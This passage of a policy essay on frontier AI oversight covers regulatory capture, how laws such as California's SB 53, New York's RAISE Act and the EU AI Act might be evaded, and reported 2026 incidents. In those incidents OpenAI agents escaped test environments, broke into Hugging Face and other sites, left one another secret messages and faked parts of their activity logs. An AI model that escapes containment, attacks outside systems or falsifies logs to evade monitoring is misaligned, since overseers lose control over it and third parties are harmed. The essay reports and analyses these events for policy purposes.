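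Hayek's argument is strongest against officials who try to find the best arrangement for everybody. An official would need to know a great deal about each hospital to decide how much it should use AI, but much less to stop a model that helps people make viruses. A regulator that confined itself to preventing a few catastrophes would therefore suffer less from ignorance than one that managed the whole technology. Courts would have the same problem, because judges would get their evidence from the same companies as the regulator, only later.

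Even people with full access can fail to understand what they see. In May 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from the company's AI agents but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Government supervisors on site might have asked about the traffic sooner, since they would have had no deadline to meet, but they might equally have accepted the first harmless explanation.

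A regulator may also be ignorant of its own mistakes. An official can expect blame for an epidemic, but if she delays a model that would have found a treatment, the patients will never know that she could have helped them. Suppose an official in the earlier example gives the harm from delay only a tenth of its true weight. She will demand seven tests instead of four, society's expected result will fall from 3.55 to 2.24, and nobody will notice.

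An agency's task can give it this bias. Leo Crowley, who ran America's deposit insurance agency from the 1930s, wanted bank supervision to discourage risk. As a review in American Affairs points out, the insurance fund had little to gain from risk-taking by banks and much to lose. An agency responsible only for AI safety would be in the same position, because it would get no credit for medical treatments found by AI.

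Legislators could reduce the problem by stating how much risk they will accept, but they rarely do. According to Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, Congress told supervisors to protect the safety and soundness of banks without specifying how safe banks should be. Supervisors have therefore decided for themselves what to restrict. If an AI law required only that models be "safe enough", nobody could prove that officials had demanded too many tests or too few.

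### Paying an official to find nothing

Ignorant officials are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, but captured ones err in favour of the firms. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. One reason is that a few firms share the gains while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a weak rule earns five companies $200 million each and costs 100 million households $10 each. Each company will pay for lawyers, lobbyists and research to get the rule, but no household will do much to save $10.

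Stigler's theory explains why an industry wants to influence its regulator but offers less guidance on how the law should respond. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied that question in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, an official oversees a monopoly whose costs the government cannot see. Sometimes the official finds proof that the costs are low, which she can report or hide but cannot invent. The monopoly keeps more profit if the government doesn't find out, so it is willing to pay her to hide the proof.

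The government can guard against bribery by rewarding the official for evidence or by making her silence less valuable. Laffont and Tirole show that the second defence weakens the monopoly's incentive to be efficient. Without the threat of bribery, the government would let the monopoly keep most of what it saved by cutting costs, which encourages efficiency but also makes hidden information very profitable. A government that fears bribery reimburses more of the monopoly's actual costs, so the monopoly has less to gain from corrupting the official.

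The same reasoning applies to an AI supervisor who finds a dangerous test result. Let Δ be what the developer gains if she hides it, and k the share of each dollar spent on influencing her that is worth something to her. She has no financial reason to hide the result if her reward for reporting it, s, satisfies

s ≥ k × Δ

Suppose an on-time launch is worth $50 million to the developer. It cannot hand over cash, so it hints at a future job, and each dollar this costs the developer is worth 40 cents to the official. The government would then have to pay her at least $20 million to report the result. Suppose instead that the law makes every model of that size wait several months whatever the official finds, so that a clean report brings the launch forward by only a week and is worth $5 million. A reward of $2 million would be enough, but safe models would have to wait too.

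Under a hard quota, a company gains nothing by paying for a favourable safety report, but it could still pay whoever measures its progress to misreport it.

Too much leniency does more damage here than too much caution, as with a badly set quota. An official who gives the harm from dangerous models a tenth of its true weight is satisfied with one test. This leaves society with −2.8, compared with 2.24 under the timid official.

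### Careers, friendships and shared beliefs

Most capture probably happens without a corrupt bargain. An engineer at the regulator knows that a developer might pay her several times her government salary, so she may hesitate to make enemies there. The legal scholar James Kwak has described a subtler process, cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's views because they admire its people and spend so much time with them.

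Supervision makes both problems worse. The dedicated team that learns a company's systems also socializes with its staff. Supervisors have wide discretion, and they promise confidentiality to get frank answers, so outsiders cannot easily see when they have become too lenient. Few people understand frontier AI, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or have friends at one. A shared outlook can also make an agency too strict. If its staff all expected a catastrophe, they might be just as slow to notice that their fears were exaggerated.

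The most systematic evidence comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways in which companies influence or escape regulation, including lobbying, private meetings and sponsoring research, and then looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from researchers' existing collection on the subject and 75 from a sample of Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article separately and then settled their disagreements.

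They counted 249 instances and found none in 11 of the articles. Ten instances concerned the revolving door, in which people move between government and the industry. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

These counts show that the channels exist, but not how often they change a decision. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection and only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample, so the totals depend heavily on who chose the articles. The two readers agreed exactly on 21 articles and on nothing in 35 before discussing their differences. The list is also very broad, and includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking copyright law, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture.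 Better evidence would compare the decisions of officials who later joined a developer with those of colleagues who did not.

### When the regulator is the threat

A regulator can also misuse its powers for its own ends or those of the government. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a central body to collect reports on internal models, but warns that it could spy on companies' abilities under the guise of safety, force them to build secret access into their models, or punish those that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta adds that a reporting system built voluntarily under a well-meaning government would pass intact to a hostile one.

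A regulator can enforce rules selectively without any new powers. Dickinson notes that no agency can pursue every violation, so officials must choose, and they may choose the company first and look for the offence afterwards. If the rules are so vague that every developer breaks at least one, officials can win concessions unrelated to safety by threatening to enforce them. In 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model and put similar pressure on OpenAI, then lifted both restrictions through what Lawfare calls informal negotiations. Whatever the officials' reasons, private bargaining makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a measure serves safety or politics.

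An agency might also drift into protecting other industries. Dean Ball, in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), imagines that California creates a small office to guard against catastrophes. No catastrophe comes, and the office's staff want to prove their worth. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and the state's powerful teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The office, which regulates the models those parents use, re-examines the developers' safety certificates, finds them inadequate and sues. The legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers.

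The story is invented, but each step is plausible even if nobody is corrupt. It depends on an agency with too little to do and vague standards. A supervisor that could act only on listed catastrophic dangers would have more trouble justifying the lawsuit. Leaving the office out of the law would not remove the unions' influence, and they might get a hasty statute against AI tutors instead.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments want the right things. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe falls outside any one country's borders and after the next election, while military advantage is immediate. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing one another to build nuclear weapons. They could do the same with AI, slowing medical research while speeding up autonomous drones. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are also far from perfect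 but wants a reason to believe that governments would improve them.

Drug and bank regulators regularly stop firms from doing profitable things, which is at least some reason to think a regulator could restrain AI developers. But those regulators oversee private firms, and Tabarrok's worry about military AI concerns what the state itself does. A regulator that licensed companies but exempted the armed forces would not address that danger.

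### Better design or less power?

Supporters of activist oversight can reply that the risk of capture is a reason to design an agency carefully, not to weaken it. A weak agency can serve an industry as well as a corrupt one can. Boeing's underfunded regulator, for example, let the company check its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. A company can also weaken a regulator by getting its budget cut, without having to win over its staff.

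But extra power does not help if officials are afraid to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over it, but never the strongest. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Closing a large bank can cause the panic that the regulator is trying to prevent. Officials might be equally reluctant to revoke the licence of a developer whose models run hospitals and government offices, and the developer would know it. Smaller powers, such as delaying one model or restricting one use, are therefore a more credible threat.

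Those who distrust officials usually prefer fixed rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, favours some regulation and thinks it worth the risk, but he said in reply to Tabarrok that more complicated proposals are easier to corrupt than a simple pause. This agrees with Laffont and Tirole, since an official with no discretion has no favourable decisions to sell.

But companies can also capture the process of writing the rule. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strict privacy protections. To head it off, legislators hurriedly passed their own law, relying partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Its definitions were vague, some of its exceptions favoured the industry, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. When a new agency took over enforcement, the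 companies commented on its draft rules, paid for research papers and hired former officials.

A useful law that is partly captured can still leave the public better off than no law. Dickinson's example does not support the strong conclusion that the real alternative to the status quo is whatever Google might wish the law to be. Dickinson accepts that the law significantly expanded people's rights and led other places to consider something similar, and that perhaps nobody acted in bad faith.

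Fixed rules also leave officials more discretion than they seem to. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" to whoever defines and measures the trigger. If the law bans any model that scores above 70 on a test, an official still has to choose the questions and decide whether a disputed answer counts.

Companies can lobby over a fixed rule mainly while legislators debate it in public, but if they win, the bad rule may last for years. A new agency head can reverse supervisors' lenient decisions much faster. Fixed rules are therefore safer when journalists and opponents follow the drafting closely, and less safe when legislators rush, as they did in California, or copy technical definitions that only the industry understands.

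A law could also separate the power to inspect from the power to halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give supervisors the same access as an employee but let them halt only the actions on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. A government would find such limited power harder to abuse, and outsiders could judge each decision more easily. But supervisors could only warn people about a danger that was not on the list, and the main attraction of activist oversight was the ability to act on unforeseen dangers.

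### Which safeguards would work?

Many proposals begin with a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for companies they supervised. Suppose a developer can offer an official an extra $1 million a year for the last ten years of her career. A two-year ban reduces the total from $10 million to $8 million, which is still very tempting. The ban deters her more by making the offer unreliable, since she has to trust an unwritten promise for two years. But it also discourages good recruits, such as an engineer who might spend three years in government but would hesitate if she then had to sit idle for two more before returning to industry.

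Higher pay would help with recruitment, and in 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that it also discourages corruption, because a well-paid official has more to lose. An official who earns $300,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, with ten years left to work, stands to lose $3 million. If she has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, her expected loss is $300,000, which outweighs a smaller bribe but is far less than the $20 million in the earlier example. With stakes as high as frontier AI's, higher pay can deter corruption only alongside blunter rules and a much better chance of exposure.

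More overseers would raise that chance. Suppose hiding the result is worth $50 million to the developer and buying one official's silence costs $20 million. The developer would gain by buying one official's silence, but buying three officials' silence would cost $60 million, more than hiding the result is worth. If each of three agencies independently has a 30 per cent chance of being captured, there is a 2.7 per cent chance that all three are captured. But the agencies will not be fully independent if their staff went to the same universities and hope to work for the same companies.

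Three agencies with a veto each would also block too many safe models. If each wrongly refuses one safe model in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will refuse 27 per cent. It would be better to let several bodies see the evidence and publish their disagreements, but give only one the power to stop a model.

Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have cheaper ways to get a second opinion. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, have another agency review their work, or examine one issue at every company at once. The last method would suit frontier AI well. If supervisors compared how five developers tested for biological dangers, a team that had grown used to one company's weak methods would find those methods harder to defend.

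Publishing a regulator's reasons for its decisions exposes leniency, but it conflicts with the secrecy that supervision depends on. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a compromise for developers' decisions that could also apply to the regulator's. The full record, including who objected, would stay confidential, but the public would learn who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. Officials could still fill such a summary with empty phrases, but outsiders could see if a supervisor had approved ten models in a row over her staff's objections, and could ask why.

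To guard against political abuse, Mehta proposes legal limits on what officials may do with companies' data, an oversight board with members from both the companies and civil society, and a clause under which the regulator's powers lapse unless the legislature renews them. Mehta says these measures would reduce the danger but not remove it. A renewal vote also gives companies a regular opportunity to demand weaker powers as a condition of renewal.

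Courts offer the strongest protection when a regulator is overbearing. A developer with good lawyers will challenge an unjustified refusal at once, and a judge can order the agency to explain its decision. An unjustified approval is unlikely to be challenged, because the developer is content with it and the people who may fall ill do not yet know they will be affected.

Courts therefore correct timid or vindictive officials much better than captured ones. In the invented payoffs used earlier, activist oversight with a failing regulator yields −20 if firms are honest and −50 if they are not. Quick appeals might raise the −20 to −5, because honest firms would win their cases, but they would hardly change the −50. Conservative oversight, whose worst payoff is −10, would still have the better worst case. To improve the worst case under activist oversight, the law would have to let somebody challenge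 approvals as vigorously as developers challenge refusals. A public advocate with access to the supervisors' files could do this, provided developers had no say in the appointment.

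## Which kind of oversight do today's laws provide, and how could a firm evade them?

Most frontier AI laws passed so far provide something close to minimal oversight. Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and to report the worst accidents. The European Union has given its officials much wider powers, but they have only begun to use them. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so the federal government relies on voluntary testing and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. None of these governments has adopted conservative oversight, because none forbids the release of a model that exceeds a fixed limit on a test the developer doesn't control.

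| | Trigger | What officials learn | Outside check | Discretion | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Being a large developer, or a critical incident | Framework, summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days | None required | Little | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | None required | Some: a new office can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
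| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Yearly audit from 2028 | Little | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU | Documents on request, reports of serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate a model | Wide | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
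| US federal government | A company's consent, or an export-control order | Whatever the company shares | Government testers, if the company agrees | Very wide | Withdrawal of the model |

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the developer may do so every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself. The developer writes the summaries on either schedule, and one with something to hide would prefer a long interval.

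*Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The law currently relies more on trust than on verification. It requires no audit, and the guide recommends that California strengthen its means of evaluating models.

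New York's RAISE Act was originally more ambitious than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is a new office inside New York's financial regulator with power to write rules. That office could move the state towards conservative oversight by defining the law's vague terms precisely, or it could do very little.

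Illinois also requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Duties to disclose and to protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

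The European rules are the closest to activist oversight, although they don't require a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. They also carry the only fine in the table that is big enough to matter to a large company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. By contrast, a fine of $1 million was too small to deter the developer in the earlier example, even if the developer was certain to be caught.

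### What are a company's own promises worth?

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tested the law as well as the company's commitment to its framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

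OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Neither its tests nor its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that ability in this model. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

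OpenAI did take some precautions. Its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers lists training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Both measures guard against customers who misuse the model, while the disputed measures would have protected the public from the model itself.

OpenAI called the wording of its own framework ambiguous, which makes the framework hard to enforce, because a court would have to decide what it meant before ruling on whether the company had broken it. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects an honest firm that misread its own document, but it also gives a dishonest firm a defence that the state could defeat only with evidence of what the firm's staff believed at the time.

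The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The case shows that outsiders can find an apparent breach by comparing a company's published framework with its published safety report. This would have been much harder if the company had published neither. It is too early to say whether a breach has legal consequences.

The disputed ability mattered a great deal by July, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working alone for days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quotes several specialists who thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of danger. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

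The wording was again ambiguous. One way a model can qualify as Critical is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the clause covered the attack, but accepted that it might require a more serious kind of flaw than those the models had used. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

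A law that enforces only a company's own promises discourages precise ones. A developer that promises ten named tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs two probably hasn't. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The company gave other reasons, and the timing is very little evidence that the law influenced it, but any company reviewing its framework that winter had a new reason to remove firm commitments.

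Illinois's audits will have the same weakness. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards. If those standards are low, even an excellent audit will only confirm that the company meets them. The developer also hires the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors at random.

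Still, an auditor with access to internal records could have settled parts of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that outsiders could not, such as when the staff first adopted their reading of the framework and whether any test had suggested greater independence in the model. No such audit is due before 2028, so nobody knows how much access auditors will get or how often they will contradict a client.

### When does an escape count as an incident?

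At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Many people would expect a law on AI incidents to cover such an attack.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes California's duty to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The duty excludes safety evaluations. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would fall below both thresholds.

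Developers may also have to report models that deceive them. New York's version of this requirement, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out, covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring and so shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The OpenAI agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during an evaluation designed to measure hacking. Conduct like this might be reportable if the exclusion covers only tests of deception. But if it covers any evaluation, a firm in bad faith could avoid many reports by calling its routine internal work an evaluation. New York's new office could settle this with a rule before the first case arises.

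The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit makes some sense, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. But OpenAI later told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and a state office could read that many reports.

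Outsiders also cannot tell whether companies obey the existing narrow duty, because companies send their reports to the state, not the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislative committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test several days later. Other escapes had less prominent victims. Mission Local reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, but the hijacking became public only through a later Reuters investigation.

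OpenAI invited outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, but limited what they could study. They covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report describes the agents' behaviour in detail, but it does not show whether managers ignored warnings, which is the evidence most relevant to bad faith.

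OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could break into a third party's systems, according to the proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would fill much of the gap. OpenAI would have had to do such monitoring in practice anyway after its very public failure, while some of its rivals have disclosed no such incidents. Monitoring would help officials only if developers also had to report what they found.

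### Slow answers

When no report was made under the incident rules, California turned to its general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, demanded records from OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

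OpenAI denies that it has been evasive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

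Some delay would be unavoidable even for a company eager to cooperate. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, using about 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and expected the review to take months. Two days of this work cost as much as the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, so the review is hard to dismiss as a pretence.

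But the size of the archive doesn't explain every missing answer. A company that can count more than 80 losses of control presumably has some record of each. It could hand over those records in a week and search for further incidents later. If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI's failure to do this is better evidence of stonewalling than the length of the wider review. No court has tested that account yet, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for its redactions, such as protecting its victims' security.

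The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, show that minimal oversight reaches further than SB 53 alone, because a prosecutor can use old laws against conduct that a new one doesn't cover. The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 80 violations would bring $400,000 in penalties. If the court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

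All of this came after the harm. The lawsuit began four months after the July attack, and a trial may be years away.

A company can also resist disclosure by challenging the law in court. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is arguing that a different Californian law, which requires summaries of training data, violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws much more widely. An honest company can bring such a case, and it may be right, but all three state laws depend heavily on compulsory disclosure, so a broad ruling against compulsory disclosure could leave very little of them in force.

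### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Commission has more ways to get an answer than an American state does, but its first inquiries have also moved slowly. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments.

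On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

The legal argument will probably be about whether the AI Act applies to a model in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. On this view, the Hugging Face attack brought OpenAI's models under the Act.

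Under that interpretation, the rules would not apply to a firm until its containment failed. The firm could train and use a dangerous model internally for a year and describe the work as research, without having any obligations to the Commission. Even an escape might not trigger the rules if it harmed only American companies.

The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that arise from development as well as use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accept this, officials could examine a developer's precautions before anything escapes. Otherwise, the widest powers in the table will have little effect on the models that outsiders know least about.

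The inquiries so far show that European officials can get replies from American companies within weeks, but not yet whether those replies were complete. The Commission has not fined either company. It is also unclear how officials would recognise an incomplete reply. A panel of scientific experts can advise them, but the companies still choose which logs to describe. Evaluating a model directly, which the Commission has the power to do, would be a better check if it tested the version that had escaped.

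### Where would an official in bad faith find room?

In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so an attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could prevent enforcement by declining to sue. In New York, the new office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. If a future federal standard were weak, a captured office could approve it without a vote in the legislature.

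California's prosecutors, by contrast, can choose which firm to pursue. OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed agents that broke into outside systems. OpenAI seems to have had more incidents, which would be a good reason to start there. A wider inquiry would make favouritism easier to detect. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories together, so its staff can compare their answers.

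California also has a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that the state is not captured by the industry.

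Few specialists work on SB 53, so an official who reads a developer's incident report may well know the person who sent it. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie guide to the law, one now works at the state office that receives these reports, one at Anthropic, and one, Dean Ball, at OpenAI. Ball proposed replacing some lawsuits with private certifiers. Nothing suggests that any of the three acted improperly.

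Federal officials have much more discretion. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice.

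A firm in bad faith could easily exploit the voluntary half of this system. It could stay out without having to say so, or submit a safer model than the one it means to sell. The companies' latest promises would not prevent this. In late September the heads of several leading developers signed a statement at the White House committing their companies to "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the commitment as voluntary.

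An official acting in bad faith could abuse export controls. Export-control officials can remove a model from the market in a day, and they applied no published safety standard that a company could show it had met. The June order showed that the American government can stop a frontier model, which sceptics of regulation had doubted. Outsiders cannot judge whether the order made anyone safer, because the framework is confidential and the two sides settled privately in 19 days.

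The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure officials can apply through purchasing alone. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let it stop both its own departments and its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government made the designation in March 2026 under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

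In August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared a defence system using Claude might fail when needed, because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

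A buyer can reasonably worry that a product will refuse to work, but the ruling lets officials do much more than decline to buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government does not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. In her view, Congress had in mind sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

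Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The claimed loss is hundreds of times the largest fine in any of the three state laws, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Other developers that want government contracts may decide to build fewer restrictions into their models, or to say less about them.

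The judges disagreed about the officials' motives, so the rulings don't establish that anyone at the Pentagon acted in bad faith. The litigation also continues. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government opposed the request. Courts are a good check on an overbearing agency only if they act quickly. Anthropic, a rich company with excellent lawyers, needed about five months to defeat one designation, and the other was still in force after eight months.

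## Can oversight start light and tighten later?

Most current laws on frontier AI collect information and forbid very little. A government could treat them as a first stage, learn about the technology, and impose limits once it knows which ones it needs. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for a version of this strategy in which governments avoid heavy rules for now while building the staff, knowledge and legal powers to act competently later.

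### Preparing to regulate

Their argument rests on four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Governments will inevitably oversee a technology with major military uses. Finally, building an institution that can oversee it well takes years, so a government that waits for the systems to arrive will be too late.

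Winter and Bullock think that people who would leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. They accept that overregulating nuclear energy probably caused many deaths by keeping dirtier power stations running, but nobody concludes from this that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as those weapons are, the state will step in, and an unprepared state may do so harshly or incompetently.

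They also reject strict precaution, which forbids any technology its maker cannot prove safe. Such a rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, although AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and authoritarian states would probably continue the research. They don't trust legislators to predict technology either. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Rules are also hard to change once they exist, and this applies to light rules too, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

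Most of the measures they recommend would give officials more information. Developers would publish what they safely could and report the rest confidentially, and auditors would later check the developers' policies and compliance. Employees could report a serious danger to a federal agency without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives its special protection only to staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Governments would also test models themselves and hire more experts than they currently need. They would set security standards for developers, because a government cannot control a model that a foreign power has stolen.

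The plan is radical mainly in how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it: "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would still be worthwhile, given what is at stake in the other 5 per cent.

They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email officials every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. A dishonest firm would also have had little reason to object, because it would have written its own email.

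### A limit that moves with the regulator's knowledge

Koh and Sanguanmoo, who showed that a hard quota gives the best guarantee against a better-informed firm, also considered a regulator who learns as the technology develops. According to Theorem 3 in Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 version, the best guarantee then comes from a quota that moves only with her own beliefs. Leaving tax revenue aside, she chooses the stopping point n to maximise

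E[V(μₙ, n)]

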